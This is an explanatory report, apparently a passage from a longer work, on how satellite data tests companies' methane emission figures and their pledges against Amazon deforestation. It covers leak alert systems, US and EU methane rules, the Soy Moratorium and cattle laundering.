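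Independent certification doesn't remove the need to compare plumes with filings. MiQ, an organisation that grades natural gas by its methane emissions, certified ExxonMobil's Poker Lake complex in the Permian. An aerial survey in 2024 detected three super-emitter events there, according to the climate news outlet Drilled, which also reported on infrared footage of gas escaping in the area. MiQ's chief executive, Georges Tijbosch, replied that footage alone could not show that the emissions were unreported. He is right, because a camera shows only that gas is escaping. Checking whether the operator reported it requires the company's records for that site and date.

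### Testing a company's figure under OGMP 2.0

OGMP 2.0, UNEP's voluntary reporting scheme, grades its members' reports by the quality of their evidence. Level 1 is a single total for an asset. Higher levels break the total down by source and replace generic emission factors with measurements, and at Level 5 the company also reconciles its inventory with measurements of whole sites. A Level 5 figure is more likely to be right than a factor-based one, but an outsider can't test the figure from the grade alone.

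Satellite estimates can be used to check a company's reported methane emissions only if the company publishes them site by site, with each site's coordinates, the dates when the company operated it and the company's ownership share. The company would also need to state whether its total counts all the methane from the sites it operates or only its share from every site it partly owns. Otherwise, a gap between the satellite estimate and the company's figure could come from different ways of dividing up a joint venture. A log of large releases, with start and end times, would make single satellite images useful too. If the log shows no release at a time when the Tanager satellite detected one, the report is incomplete, whatever the yearly total.

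Suppose a company reports that a compressor station emits 200 tonnes of methane a year, and a satellite detects a plume there of 1.5 tonnes an hour. At that rate, the station would take five and a half days to emit the reported total, so one image can't refute the report. But if ten of 20 clear images taken at random times show such a plume, the station probably leaks between 27 and 73 percent of the time. Even the lower figure gives about 3,600 tonnes a year, 18 times what the company reported. Errors in the wind estimates could not explain a difference that large.

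A low figure is much harder to confirm. Suppose a site markets 100 million cubic metres of gas a year and reports an intensity of 0.1 percent, the average for Level 5 sites in 2024. Its reported emissions would be about 68 tonnes a year, or 8 kg an hour, less than a tenth of Tanager's detection threshold. Twenty blank images would be consistent with the reported figure, but also with steady emissions ten times as high. Drones or sensors on the ground could distinguish these cases, but drones and sensors inside the fence generally need the operator's cooperation.

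An outsider can sometimes refute a company's reported methane total without any site-level reports. If a company reported 10,000 tonnes for all its operations and satellites found 13,700 tonnes a year at a plant it operated and wholly owned, the total would be too low. If it owned only half the plant, its share would be 6,850 tonnes, which could fit within the total if the company counts emissions by ownership. Refuting a total this way requires a secure attribution, a record of who owns the plant, and enough images of one large source. Confirming a total would require measuring all the company's sites, including the many that emit too little for a point-source imager to detect. A regional total from an area flux mapper could replace those measurements only where one company operates nearly everything in the area.

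## What happens after a satellite reports a leak?

Most leak reports get no reply. The United Nations alerts governments to large methane leaks and gets an answer to about one alert in eight. In the United States, about half of those Carbon Mapper notifies respond. But in California, operators answered 94 percent of the state regulator's notices even before the law required them to act on them.

### The United Nations' alerts

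UNEP's observatory, IMEO, has run the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) since 2023. Software searches satellite images for possible plumes, and analysts check what it finds. If a plume comes from an oil or gas site, IMEO writes to the government's nominated contact, and to the company if it belongs to OGMP 2.0. The contact should then have the cause investigated and report back, but UNEP cannot require this.

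*An Eye on Methane 2025* (UNEP, 2025) counts an alert as answered when the contact sends detailed information about the leak and any action taken to stop it. The response rate was 1 percent in 2024 and a little over 12 percent in 2025. By June 2026, UNEP had sent more than 5,000 alerts and the rate was 13 percent (UNEP, 2026).

Part of the rise from 1 to 12 percent may come from a change in counting. Until 2025 IMEO sent a separate alert for every plume. It now groups plumes by source, so one reply about a site with ten plumes can count as one answer out of one, where before it might have counted as one out of ten. UNEP partly credits closer contact with governments, which probably helped too. It says that 88 percent of sources, more than 900, still had no response in 2025, which implies that about 120 of a little over 1,000 sources did.

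A reply to an alert doesn't mean the leak has stopped. Reuters' *Super-warming methane gas is being tackled too slowly, UN says* (2025) describes the earlier 1 percent as the share of alerts that resulted in action, but it is the share that received replies. UNEP has received replies about a platform in the Gulf of Thailand whose operator was still planning a repair and a source in the Gulf of Mexico that kept leaking after the first attempts to fix it. Replies can also be wrong. In the Argentine province of Neuquén, inspectors who visited a site after an alert found that it had released gas without burning it, contrary to the operator's first reports. Some operators may also repair a leak without telling anyone, so an unanswered alert doesn't necessarily mean the leak is unrepaired.

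UNEP separately counts the sources where it has confirmed a reduction in emissions. There were 25 in October 2025, about one for every five sources about which it had received a response. By November 2026 there were 46, in 13 countries, according to Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026).

The count covers reductions that MARS "facilitated or verified", so some of these leaks would have stopped without an alert. In June 2025 strong wind blew out a flare in Libya's Zaggut basin, and the operator relit it after about four hours, probably too soon for an alert to have made the difference. There is stronger evidence that alerts helped in Turkmenistan, where IMEO reported a leaking pipeline in October 2024. Satellites detected the leak again on 22 June 2025, and the state company Turkmengaz repaired it two days later. An alert also led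 to the repair of a leak in Algeria that had lasted for decades.

Response rates differ widely between countries. In June 2026, ten countries had rates of at least 80 percent. If the global rate of 13 percent covers the same alerts, those ten received at most about 16 percent of the total (0.13 ÷ 0.8), so most alerts went to countries that seldom reply. UNEP wants to help countries reach 80 percent by 2030. Azerbaijan, Canada, Iraq and Libya reached that level between June and November, which brought the number of countries to 13, so one of the original ten has presumably fallen below it.

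### Carbon Mapper's notices

Carbon Mapper writes directly to operators and regulators in the United States. In a pilot between August and December 2025, it sent 60 notices about more than 50 sources. Carbon Mapper reports that its notices helped stop or reduce emissions from ten of these sources, as state agencies, operators or later observations confirmed. Recipients investigated five more sources, and later observations of these showed nothing above Tanager's detection threshold.

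Carbon Mapper sent 460 notices to companies in 13 states in 2026, according to *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug* (Colman, Weise and Schonhardt, 2026). Its chief executive, Riley Duren, said only about half of the recipients had responded. This figure counts recipients, not notices, so a company that received 40 notices may count only once. Duren attributed the response rate to differences in the incentives and penalties states offer for fixing leaks and to a lack of staff in many states, and said the absence of a national policy doesn't help.

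### California's programme

The California Air Resources Board (CARB) buys Tanager detections from Carbon Mapper. *From Detection to Mitigation* (Phillips, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that CARB staff match each plume to a facility and email the operator a response form designed for that type of site.

Since April 2024, oil and gas operators have had to act on these notices. Under the rule, *Remotely Detected Emission Plumes* in the California Code of Regulations, CARB has seven business days from receiving the data to send a notice. The operator has five days to inspect the site with an infrared camera or a gas detector. It must search until it finds the source or has checked all the equipment it controls within 100 metres of the reported location, and report to CARB within 72 hours of the inspection. If a component such as a valve is leaking, the state's ordinary repair deadlines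 apply. For other unintentional releases, the repair deadline is two days. If an operator's records show that it was venting gas at the time, such as for maintenance, it can report that instead of inspecting.

The rule also allows up to 72 hours for the data to reach CARB. If everyone uses the full time, CARB receives the operator's report about three weeks after the satellite's pass. Some repairs are much faster. In July 2025, failing equipment in a Kern County oil and gas field was repaired within 24 hours of the notice, according to CARB's *California's methane satellite helps stop 10 large leaks*. All ten leaks in that title were at oil and gas facilities. By June 2026, Carbon Mapper put the programme's total at 26 large emission events, some of which may have been at other kinds of site.

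The duty to inspect doesn't apply to every industry. The Los Angeles Times reports that landfills produce about 41 percent of California's methane. CARB at first relied on voluntary cooperation for sites outside the oil and gas rule, but it has since added satellite detection to its landfill regulation too, according to Mondaq.

### How much does a legal duty explain?

| System | Who gets the notice | Duty to respond | Share answered | Confirmed results |
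|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | A government contact, and the company if it is in OGMP 2.0 | None | 1% in 2024, 12% in 2025, 13% by June 2026 | 46 sources by November 2026 |
| Carbon Mapper | Operators and state regulators | No federal duty in operation; states vary | About half of recipients in 2026 | 10 sources in the 2025 pilot |
| CARB | The operator | For oil and gas, since April 2024 | 94% of notices from surveys before the duty | 26 events from May 2025 to June 2026 |

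The 94 percent response rate in CARB (2024) comes from aircraft surveys in 2020, 2021 and 2023, before California law specifically required operators to act on a plume notice. Making replies compulsory could raise that rate by at most 6 percentage points. The law may matter more for what happens after a reply, because it sets deadlines for inspection and repair and lets CARB use the data for enforcement.

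The sender's authority probably explains more. CARB already regulated oil and gas operators, and a company that ignores a letter from its regulator risks closer attention even if the law doesn't require an answer. Carbon Mapper has no such power, and it has to work out who operates a site before it can write to them. UNEP's alerts pass through a government office, and this extra step may fail if the office has no staff for the work or no influence over the operator.

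Argentina and Yemen fit this explanation. Argentine provinces own their oil and gas, and provincial officials can send inspectors and have answered every alert. Yemen's contact works inside the national oil company, SEPOC, so alerts reach an organisation that can act on them. SEPOC has also answered every alert, despite lacking methane detection equipment, and has temporarily shut down fields when repairs failed. A shortage of equipment or money therefore does not always prevent a response, though it may elsewhere.

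Some operators only need to be told about a leak. In 40 percent of the cases from CARB's aircraft surveys, the operator hadn't known about the emissions. Another notification is unlikely to sway an operator who already knows about a leak and has decided not to fix it. *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, the IEA's guide for governments, written with IMEO, acknowledges that turning alerts into action may require further measures.

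### The US Super Emitter Program

EPA designed its Super Emitter Program to give outsiders' detections legal force. Mondaq's *EPA Finalizes Methane Emission Regulations* describes the procedure. An EPA-certified third party, using EPA-approved remote-sensing technology, detects a release of at least 100 kg of methane an hour and submits the data to EPA. If the submission is complete and EPA finds no clear error in it, EPA notifies the operator, who has five days to begin an investigation and 15 days to submit a report, which EPA makes public. The operator must investigate even if the gas came from equipment that the methane standards don't cover, but must correct the problem only if the investigation shows a breach of the standards.

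The programme is still law, but it has not started. President Trump said at a rally in Texas on 27 October 2026, "I'm officially terminating Biden's expensive and unnecessary methane regulations." A speech cannot repeal a federal rule, and EPA published only a proposal two days later.

| Date | Step | Effect on the programme |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Final rule | Created it |
| July and late 2025 | Interim final rule, then final rule | Postponed its start to 22 January 2027 |
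| 7 October 2026 | Announcement by EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin | None |
| 27 October 2026 | Trump's speech | None |
| 29 October 2026 | Proposed rule | Would abolish it, if EPA makes the rule final |

The National Law Review's *EPA's Second OOOOb/c Proposal* gives the dates of the postponement (OOOOb/c is the code for the 2024 methane standards). EPA set a hearing for 16 November and a comment deadline of 16 December, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Oil and Gas Methane and VOC Regulations* (2026). On 3 December Pilchen, Pettit and Sullivan (2026), in *Unpacking EPA's Proposed Methane Emission Rule Changes*, still described the changes as proposed. The programme will start on 22 January unless EPA finalises the rule or delays the programme again.

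A court could bring it into force sooner, because environmental groups have asked the federal appeals court in Washington to strike down the postponement. *EPA's Second Round Of Methane Rollbacks* (2026), by the law firm Duane Morris, reports that at the hearing on 14 October the judges were sceptical of EPA's reasons but also pressed the groups on an earlier ruling that had upheld a similar delay. The firm advises operators to keep their leak detection in place and notes that federal changes do not remove state duties.

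### The EU methane regulation

The European Union's methane regulation, in force since 4 August 2024, requires energy companies in the EU to measure their methane emissions, repair leaks and limit venting and flaring. Importers must also show that, for fuel under contracts signed or renewed since that date, producers monitor and report emissions to a standard equivalent to the EU's. A foreign producer that refuses to measure its emissions could therefore lose European sales, even if its own government ignores UN alerts. But the importer requirement concerns monitoring and reporting, so a producer with a large leak could still qualify if it measured and reported the leak properly.

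That duty was due to apply from 1 January 2027. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed a one-year delay, and on 22 October the European Parliament voted for three years. On 19 November, negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed on two years, and Parliament approved the deal a week later by 341 votes to 224, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers*. The Council of Ministers still had to endorse the deal before it could become law. It would move the start to 1 January 2029 and give importers until May 2030 to show that the contracts comply.

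The EU has also weakened penalties. Arab News' *EU countries, Parliament agree to delay methane regulation by two years* (2026) reports that the Commission decided in July to waive them for three years, while Colman and colleagues say the change allows countries to suspend them.

### The industry's case and the reply

Opponents of the US rules emphasise cost. EPA estimates that its October proposal would save $45 billion, and Zeldin argues in Common Dreams' *Trump 'Environmental Destruction Agency Continues Its Rampage' With Methane Pollution Rollback* that burdens on producers make heating and driving less affordable. The American Petroleum Institute wants a "more workable approach" with greater regulatory certainty. Small producers have long complained about the cost of methane controls. But the $45 billion estimate covers the whole proposal, including looser rules on flaring and small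 wells, so it is little help in estimating the cost of investigating satellite detections.

Critics of the Super Emitter Program also argued that EPA was delegating enforcement to private groups without authority from Congress. EPA replied that it was using its power to gather information. It now says that parts of the programme, including the certification of third parties, lack an adequate legal basis. A court could accept that argument even if the programme is useful.

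EPA also argues that the programme would add little, because the agency's remaining rules on monitoring and equipment should prevent large leaks. The National Law Review points out that the same proposal might weaken or remove some of those rules. The California surveys are further evidence against EPA's argument. The state requires oil and gas operators to inspect their equipment every quarter, yet many recipients of CARB's notices had been unaware of their emissions. Some of them, however, may have run sites that the inspection rules don't cover.

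In Europe the argument is mainly about supply. The war in Iran has disrupted energy markets, and importers warned that they might not find enough fuel that meets the rules. The US ambassador to the EU said the penalties were too great a risk for American oil companies. Jutta Paulus, a German Green member of the European Parliament, told Colman and colleagues that independent studies had found enough compliant gas on the market to supply the EU twice over. That is a good answer to the claim that too little exists, but importers could still worry about losing it to other buyers while supplies are tight.

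Paulus also argues that leaks themselves reduce supply, since nobody can sell gas that has escaped. CARB's *California Satellite Methane Project Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that between May and December 2025, the programme prevented the loss of more than $800,000 worth of gas and produced more than $3 million in climate benefits. On those figures, the repairs were worth nearly four times as much to the public as the gas was to its owners. Some repairs will therefore be worthwhile for everyone else even though they cost the operator more than the gas is worth, and a voluntary system is least likely to get those repairs made.

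## How do satellites test a promise not to destroy forest?

A promise to buy nothing from newly cleared forest is easier to check from space than a methane figure. Methane from a leak disperses within minutes, but a clearing stays visible for months or years, so an analyst whose view is blocked by cloud can look again later. The analyst compares a map of clearings with a map of farms. The result depends on what counts as forest, whether legal clearing breaks the promise and where each farm ends.

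### How a clearing appears in an image

Leaves absorb most red light and reflect a lot of near-infrared light, which is just beyond what the eye can see. Bare soil reflects more red and usually less near-infrared. Analysts often combine the two in a vegetation index:

index = (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)

Suppose a forest reflects 40 percent of near-infrared light and 3 percent of red, which gives it an index of 0.86. If someone clears it and leaves soil that reflects 25 and 18 percent, the index drops to 0.16. Drought or a light fire can also cause smaller drops, and new grass on cleared land can soon push the index back up, so analysts also look at texture and shape. Forest canopy looks rough because tall trees cast shadows on shorter ones, while a new pasture looks smooth and often has straight edges.

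Radar helps where cloud is constant. A radar satellite sends out its own microwaves, which pass through cloud, and records what comes back. Branches and leaves scatter some of them back, so the signal usually weakens once the trees are gone. Wet soil or felled trunks can keep the signal strong for a while, so a second pass may be needed to confirm the change.

### Brazil's survey, its alerts and the global maps

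PRODES, the yearly survey by Brazil's National Institute for Space Research (INPE), is the standard reference for forest pledges in the Amazon. Analysts compare each year's image with the previous one and outline the areas that have lost native vegetation, as Almeida, Amaral and colleagues explain in *O uso dos dados do Prodes para avaliar a conformidade ambiental* (2026), INPE's guide to checking farms. The analysts mask the areas they mapped in earlier years so that the same land isn't counted twice.

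The official deforestation rate counts only clearings of at least 6.25 hectares. INPE's analysts originally traced clearings from printed images at a scale of 1:250,000, on which 6.25 hectares is one square millimetre. INPE has kept that minimum to keep yearly totals comparable, but it now publishes clearings of 1 to 6.25 hectares in a separate file.

Until 2023, PRODES relied mainly on Landsat images. According to INPE's *A taxa consolidada de desmatamento para os nove estados da Amazônia Legal* (2025), an average of 277,000 square kilometres a year went unobserved between 2000 and 2023, an area larger than the United Kingdom. In 2024 INPE switched to Sentinel-2 images, with radar for cloudy areas, and observed all the priority areas for that year's first estimate.

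PRODES comes out too late to stop a clearing in progress, so INPE also runs DETER, which sends frequent alerts to the environmental enforcement agency. DETER's original design used 250-metre pixels to find clearings larger than 25 hectares (Diniz, 2015). Clearings were becoming smaller on average, so more of them fell below that threshold, and INPE has since moved to finer images. DETER shows the trend in deforestation but doesn't supply the official rate, according to the Brazilian research institute IPAM (*Decline in deforestation alerts highlights the impact of public policies*).

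Global Forest Watch, a website run by the World Resources Institute, covers other countries too. It offers a yearly map of tree-cover loss and combines several sets of alerts for the tropics.

| System | Pixel size | Smallest clearing mapped | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRODES | 30 m until 2023, 10 m since | 6.25 ha for the official rate, 1 ha in a separate file | Yearly |
| DETER, original version | 250 m | 25 ha | Near-daily |
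| DETER, later version | About 60 m | About 3 ha | Near-daily |
| Global Forest Watch, yearly map | 30 m | 0.09 ha, or one pixel | Yearly |
| Global Forest Watch, alerts | 10 to 30 m | About 0.1 ha for radar | Days to weeks, depending on satellite and cloud |

INPE researcher Almeida (2025) puts the accuracy of PRODES above 93 percent. As in the methane release tests, an overall score is easy to misread. In 2024 PRODES recorded new clearing on about 0.1 percent of the Brazilian Amazon, so a map showing no new clearing would have been more than 99 percent correct by area.

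Most of the evidence on errors concerns clearings the maps miss. When INPE made a more detailed map of land cleared by the end of 2020, it found clearings that PRODES had missed. INPE (2025) attributes this to the timing of PRODES images and the finer detail of Sentinel-2. A comparison with 5-metre images of two sites in the Brazilian Amazon found that the yearly map on Global Forest Watch detected loss more accurately than PRODES, but both underestimated it. The Global Forest Watch map missed many disturbances smaller than 2 hectares, even though its pixels cover less than a tenth of a hectare.

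### The overlay test

To get from a clearing to a supplier, analysts use Brazil's Rural Environmental Registry, in which landholders record the boundaries of their properties. Following the guide by Almeida and colleagues, a buyer would check a farm in the Amazon like this:

1. Take the PRODES map of yearly clearings. Leave out clearings under 6.25 hectares and any "residue", which is a clearing that analysts missed in the year it happened and found later.
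2. Apply the cut-off date, keeping only clearings whose satellite image is more recent.
3. Lay the farm's registered boundary over the remaining clearings.
4. Ignore any overlap that lies entirely within 60 metres of the boundary, because neither map is precise enough to show which side it is on.
5. Block the supplier if another overlap remains.

Suppose a neighbour's 40-hectare clearing crosses onto a farm along one kilometre of the boundary. If it reaches 50 metres into the farm, the overlap is 5 hectares and the farm passes. If it reaches 90 metres, the overlap is 9 hectares and the farm fails, unless a closer look shows that one of the maps is wrong.

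The image date in step 2 can also be misleading, because PRODES shows only that the trees disappeared between one image and the next. Land cleared in early July 2008, just before a cut-off of 22 July, might first appear as cleared in an image from August. Between 2008 and 2023, the images for a single year's survey were spread over 177 days on average. In 2024 they were spread over 47 days, so the dates of recent clearings are more reliable.

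INPE's advice on residues, which are clearings that analysts record late, favours the farmer. If images show forest standing in 2020 and gone in 2021, but analysts miss the change until 2022, the clearing must have happened after 2008. INPE still advises buyers not to count it, because its exact date is uncertain.

### How the rules change the verdict

Under the Amazon Soy Moratorium, which began in 2006, grain traders promised not to buy soy from Amazon land cleared after a cut-off date. Other schemes use the same satellite maps with different cut-off dates and minimum clearing sizes, so the same clearing can pass under one scheme and fail under another.

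| Scheme | Cut-off date | Clearing that counts in the Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Soy Moratorium | 22 July 2008 | More than 25 ha, with soy on it |
| Meatpackers' agreements with prosecutors | 22 July 2008 | More than 6.25 ha |
| Rural credit | 31 July 2019 | More than 6.25 ha in total |
| EU deforestation regulation | 31 December 2020 | 0.5 ha or more |

If a farmer cleared 30 hectares with a permit in 2015 and now grows soy there, the moratorium bars its signatories from buying that soy. The clearing is too early to count against the farm under the credit rules or the EU regulation.

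The definition of forest matters as much as the date. PRODES counts primary forest as lost only when it has been completely removed or when gradual degradation has destroyed the whole canopy. Because of the mask, clearing forest that grew back after an earlier clearing doesn't count. Fire and logging that thin a forest without destroying the canopy don't count either. The PRODES rate fell by 28 percent in 2024, but the rate of forest degradation rose by 271 percent, according to *Beyond the reporting of disturbed areas* (2026), which analyses DETER data. Burn scars were the most frequent type of degradation. A company could therefore keep a promise about deforestation while fires damaged much of the forest on its suppliers' land.

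PRODES also doesn't distinguish legal from illegal clearing. Brazil's Forest Code generally requires landowners in the Amazon to keep forest on 80 percent of their property and lets them clear the rest. A buyer who wants to exclude only illegal clearing needs a satellite map, each farm's clearing permits, and a calculation of how much forest the farm must keep.

Those calculations can produce very different answers. Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* that Amazon soy farms have only about 60,000 hectares of forest that their owners could still clear legally. CSR/UFMG (2026), a research centre at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, puts the area that could qualify for permits at 835,000 hectares. The two groups may define soy farms or eligible land differently, but the fourteenfold gap suggests that determining whether a clearing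 is legal is much harder than detecting it.

The choice of boundary can also change whether a farm passes. For example, a farm might have 500 hectares of soy on land cleared in 2003 and a separate 100-hectare pasture cleared in 2018. It fails the 2008 cut-off if the buyer checks the whole property, but passes if the buyer checks only the soy field. Landholders often declare the registered boundary themselves, so an owner could make the rest of the farm look compliant by registering the pasture as a separate property.

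### False alarms and who pays for them

Trees on a satellite map aren't always forest. The global map on Global Forest Watch shows loss of any tree cover, so the routine harvest of a eucalyptus plantation can look like deforestation. Similarly, if a map marks a coffee or cocoa farm with shade trees as forest on the cut-off date, a farmer who later replaces old trees will seem to have cleared forest. PRODES tracks only primary forest, so it should avoid many of these errors if analysts identified that forest correctly at the start.

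People can catch many false alarms by looking at sharper images. Analysts at MapBiomas, a mapping network, check alerts against images with 3.7-metre pixels and reject any alerts caused by forestry, ordinary farming or seasonal change.

Even a low error rate can affect many farmers when most farms are compliant. Suppose a trader screens 100,000 farms, of which 2,000 have cleared forest after the cut-off. The test correctly flags 1,800 of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 98,000, or 980 farms. If the trader blocks every flagged farm, more than a third of those blocked would be compliant.

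When a trader blocks a farmer, the farmer bears most of the immediate loss, because the trader can usually buy from someone else while the farmer still has a harvest to sell. The owner or a representative can contest a clearing on the PRODES map by sending INPE the farm's registration number and the identifier of each disputed clearing, ideally with photographs or a technical report. INPE replies within 60 days and corrects any error in the official data by its next release. That may be too late for the current harvest, and a smallholder may struggle to put the request together. A farmer who had a permit, or whose forest has grown back, can't get the clearing removed, because the map correctly shows that the forest was cleared.

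### How the Soy Moratorium worked

In 2006 Greenpeace linked the US traders Cargill, Bunge and ADM to deforestation in the Amazon. Within months, two trade associations whose members bought about 90 percent of the region's soy announced the moratorium. As *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) describes, the traders first set the cut-off date for clearing at July 2006. They later moved it to 22 July 2008 to match the Forest Code, in effect forgiving two years of clearing. In 2016 they renewed the moratorium indefinitely.

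A working group of traders, campaigners and government agencies carried out the overlay test for the whole industry. Every year it commissioned a map of soy fields and looked for soy on land that PRODES showed as cleared after the cut-off. It checked municipalities with more than 5,000 hectares of soy, which contained 98 percent of the soy area in the 2018/19 season, according to Rausch in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium*. It then used the property registry, satellite data and field visits to list the farms in breach. Traders had to stop buying from those farms, and independent auditors reviewed their supplier lists each year, as the Associated Press reported in *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur* (2026).

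Farmers largely stopped clearing forest directly for soy. Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues (2015) found in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* that nearly 30 percent of soy expansion in the Amazon replaced forest in the two years before the agreement. By 2014 the share was about 1 percent, although the soy area had grown by 1.3 million hectares. Farmers had plenty of older pasture to plant instead. Greenpeace put the share at 4 percent in July 2025, according to Swissinfo's *Sustainable soy*.

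### How much forest it saved

The fall from 30 percent to 1 percent doesn't show how much forest the moratorium saved. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon had started falling before 2006, and the government was expanding reserves and punishing illegal clearing at the same time.

Heilmayr and colleagues separated these effects by comparing several kinds of land. After 2006, the yearly deforestation rate in the Amazon fell by 0.98 percentage points more on land suitable for soy than on unsuitable land. But the rate also fell more on suitable land in the neighbouring Cerrado, a savanna region outside the moratorium, by 0.42 points. That leaves 0.56 points that the Cerrado trend can't explain. The full statistical model, which also adjusts for differences between places and for economic conditions, gives 0.66 points, with a 95 percent range of 0.34 to 0.98.

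Over ten years, this comes to about 18,000 square kilometres of forest, give or take 9,000, or 35 percent less clearing than there would otherwise have been on soy-suitable land. The method assumes that, without the moratorium, the difference in clearing between suitable and unsuitable land would have changed in the same way in both regions. Nobody can test that directly, but the trends before 2006 were similar.

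The objection about government policy is therefore partly right. The moratorium accounts for only about a quarter of the fall in deforestation on soy-suitable Amazon land, and it relied on public maps and registries. Heilmayr and colleagues found the largest reduction, 1.53 points, where the working group monitored and farms were in the property registry, and no significant effect where neither condition held.

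It is less clear whether the moratorium pushed clearing into the Cerrado. Gibbs and colleagues found that 11 to 23 percent of yearly soy expansion there replaced native vegetation from 2007 to 2013, but that clearing might have happened without the moratorium. If soy farmers had simply moved across the border into the Cerrado, clearing should have increased most on suitable land nearby. Heilmayr and colleagues found no such increase, though they couldn't rule out effects further away.

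Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, estimated that clearing displaced to other parts of Brazil offsets 43 to 50 percent of the forest saved by soy pledges. Their estimate covers existing and proposed pledges together, so it doesn't apply directly to the moratorium. If the same percentages held for the moratorium, its net saving would be about 9,000 to 10,000 square kilometres instead of 18,000. Extending strict monitoring to the Cerrado could have reduced displacement. Gollnow and colleagues, in a 2022 study summarised by the food research platform TABLE, calculated that deforestation for soy there could have been 46 percent lower if companies had applied their pledges as effectively as in the Amazon.

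The moratorium also covered only the land where soy was growing, so a farmer could sell soy from an old field while clearing forest for cattle elsewhere on the same property. A trader could then truthfully claim that its soy came from eligible land while buying from someone who had recently destroyed forest. Gibbs and colleagues found at least 627 soy farms in Mato Grosso, the largest soy-producing state, that had cleared forest illegally during the moratorium, but traders had excluded only 115 for breaching it. On average, the moratorium doesn't seem to have led farmers to clear more forest for other uses. Heilmayr and colleagues found no significant increase in such clearing on Amazon soy farms, compared with farms in the Cerrado.

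### The traders' withdrawal

Soy producers had long objected, correctly, that the moratorium penalised clearing that Brazilian law allowed, and some landowners did lose a market for legally cleared land. Rausch and colleagues argue that the overall burden was small. They estimate that ending the pact makes only about 739,000 hectares of legally cleared, soy-suitable land newly eligible, and they found no sign that the pact had lowered the prices farmers received. Their study received funding from WWF-Switzerland, and WWF-Brazil and Greenpeace Brazil joined the court case to defend the pact, but the data and code are public.

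Opponents challenged the moratorium as a cartel and used state tax laws against it. In August 2025 staff at Brazil's antitrust agency, CADE, opened proceedings against two trade associations and about 30 companies, according to the law firm Lefosse's *Soy Moratorium* (2026). The complainants called the pact a collective boycott by buyers. CADE's staff ordered the pact suspended and, as Swissinfo reported, told the working group to stop its audits and take down its documents. A federal court blocked the order within days, and in November a Supreme Court judge froze all the related cases.

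The tax law had more effect. From 1 January 2026, Mato Grosso denied tax breaks to companies that joined environmental agreements stricter than the law. The head of the state's soy producers' association told the Associated Press that those companies received about 4 billion reais ($743.5 million) a year in incentives. Within days, Abiove, which represents many of the largest traders, announced its withdrawal from the moratorium. By July, the moratorium's website listed no companies as signatories, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026).

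On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium was constitutional but that states could deny tax breaks to its members, as Sá Pessoa reported in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (2026). CADE dismissed its case in September and closed it permanently on 7 October, without deciding whether the moratorium had broken competition law. Traders are therefore free to rejoin, but they would lose their tax breaks in Mato Grosso.

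PRODES and the property registry still exist, so outsiders can still look for soy on recently cleared land. But the shared list of excluded farms is gone, and so is the promise that made such soy a breach. Tesco, Lidl and other European supermarkets told the traders in January that they would keep to the old rule and refuse soy from Amazon land cleared after 2008, according to Brasil 247's *Varejo europeu mantém veto à soja da Amazônia após saída da moratória*. The supermarkets also asked each trader to describe its own controls and commit to independent verification.

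Rausch and colleagues project that the end of the moratorium will cause an extra 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years, plus or minus 0.67 million. That is about 1,400 square kilometres a year, a quarter of the 5,796 square kilometres INPE estimated were cleared in 2025 (*Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2025 é de 5.796 km2*, 2025). Total clearing has continued to fall so far. DETER alerts in the Amazon covered 2,874 square kilometres between August 2025 and July 2026, the lowest figure in the series (Almeida, 2026). This doesn't refute the projection, because the traders left partway through that period and landowners may take years to respond. Stronger enforcement could also hide the effect in the total. Researchers would have to repeat Heilmayr and colleagues' comparison of soy-suitable land with other land to find it.

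## How does cattle from cleared land get past the monitoring?

Cattle from cleared land can reach a slaughterhouse through a ranch that passes every satellite check. Cattle move from ranch to ranch, and meatpackers routinely check only the last one. Soy is easier to monitor because a field stays in one place, where an analyst can compare it with a map of clearings.

### The ranches and the records

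An Amazon steer is often born on one ranch, raised on a second and fattened on a third. In *Brazil's cattle supply chain is contaminated with deforestation*, Gibbs, Skidmore and colleagues report that cattle in the states of Pará and Mato Grosso pass through three farms on average before slaughter. The ranch that sells to the slaughterhouse is the direct supplier, and the earlier ones are indirect suppliers. Even ranches that handle every stage usually buy some animals from elsewhere.

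The cattle's route could be traced through two official records, the Rural Environmental Registry of property boundaries and the animal transit permit, or GTA. Ranchers must register a GTA before they move cattle to another establishment or to slaughter. It lists the number, sex and age of the animals, the reason for the move, and the properties of origin and destination. The government uses these permits to control disease, by checking where animals have been when there is an outbreak.

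The two records are hard to combine. Pará requires each permit to include the property's registry number, but only 20 percent did when the state's animal health agency last reported a figure. For the rest, an analyst has to match farm and owner names, which fails if a name is mistyped, the land is rented, or the permit is in a relative's name.

Access to the records is also uneven. Property boundaries are in public databases. Gibbs and colleagues could download four million transit permits from open state websites, but access has narrowed since Brazil passed a data protection law in 2018. A slaughterhouse receives the permit and registry number of the ranch that sells to it, but nobody has to send it the permits for the cattle's earlier sales. Federal prosecutors can now automatically compare transit permits with property boundaries, while campaigners and journalists have only some of the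 permits.

### How 300 calves lose their origin

Suppose ranch A cleared forest illegally and Brazil's environment agency has embargoed it. It sells 300 calves to ranch B, which has cleared nothing. B adds 200 calves born on its own land, fattens all 500 and sells them to a slaughterhouse. The slaughterhouse compares B's boundary with the map of clearings, finds no overlap and accepts all the cattle, although 60 percent came from A.

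Cattle from cleared land can get past the monitoring through cattle laundering, which The Cattle Site's *Greenpeace links JBS to cattle from illegal Brazil land* describes as moving cattle from an irregular property to one with a clean record. A slaughterhouse that buys from the second property has applied its purchasing rule correctly, and that property's owner may not know that the first is under embargo.

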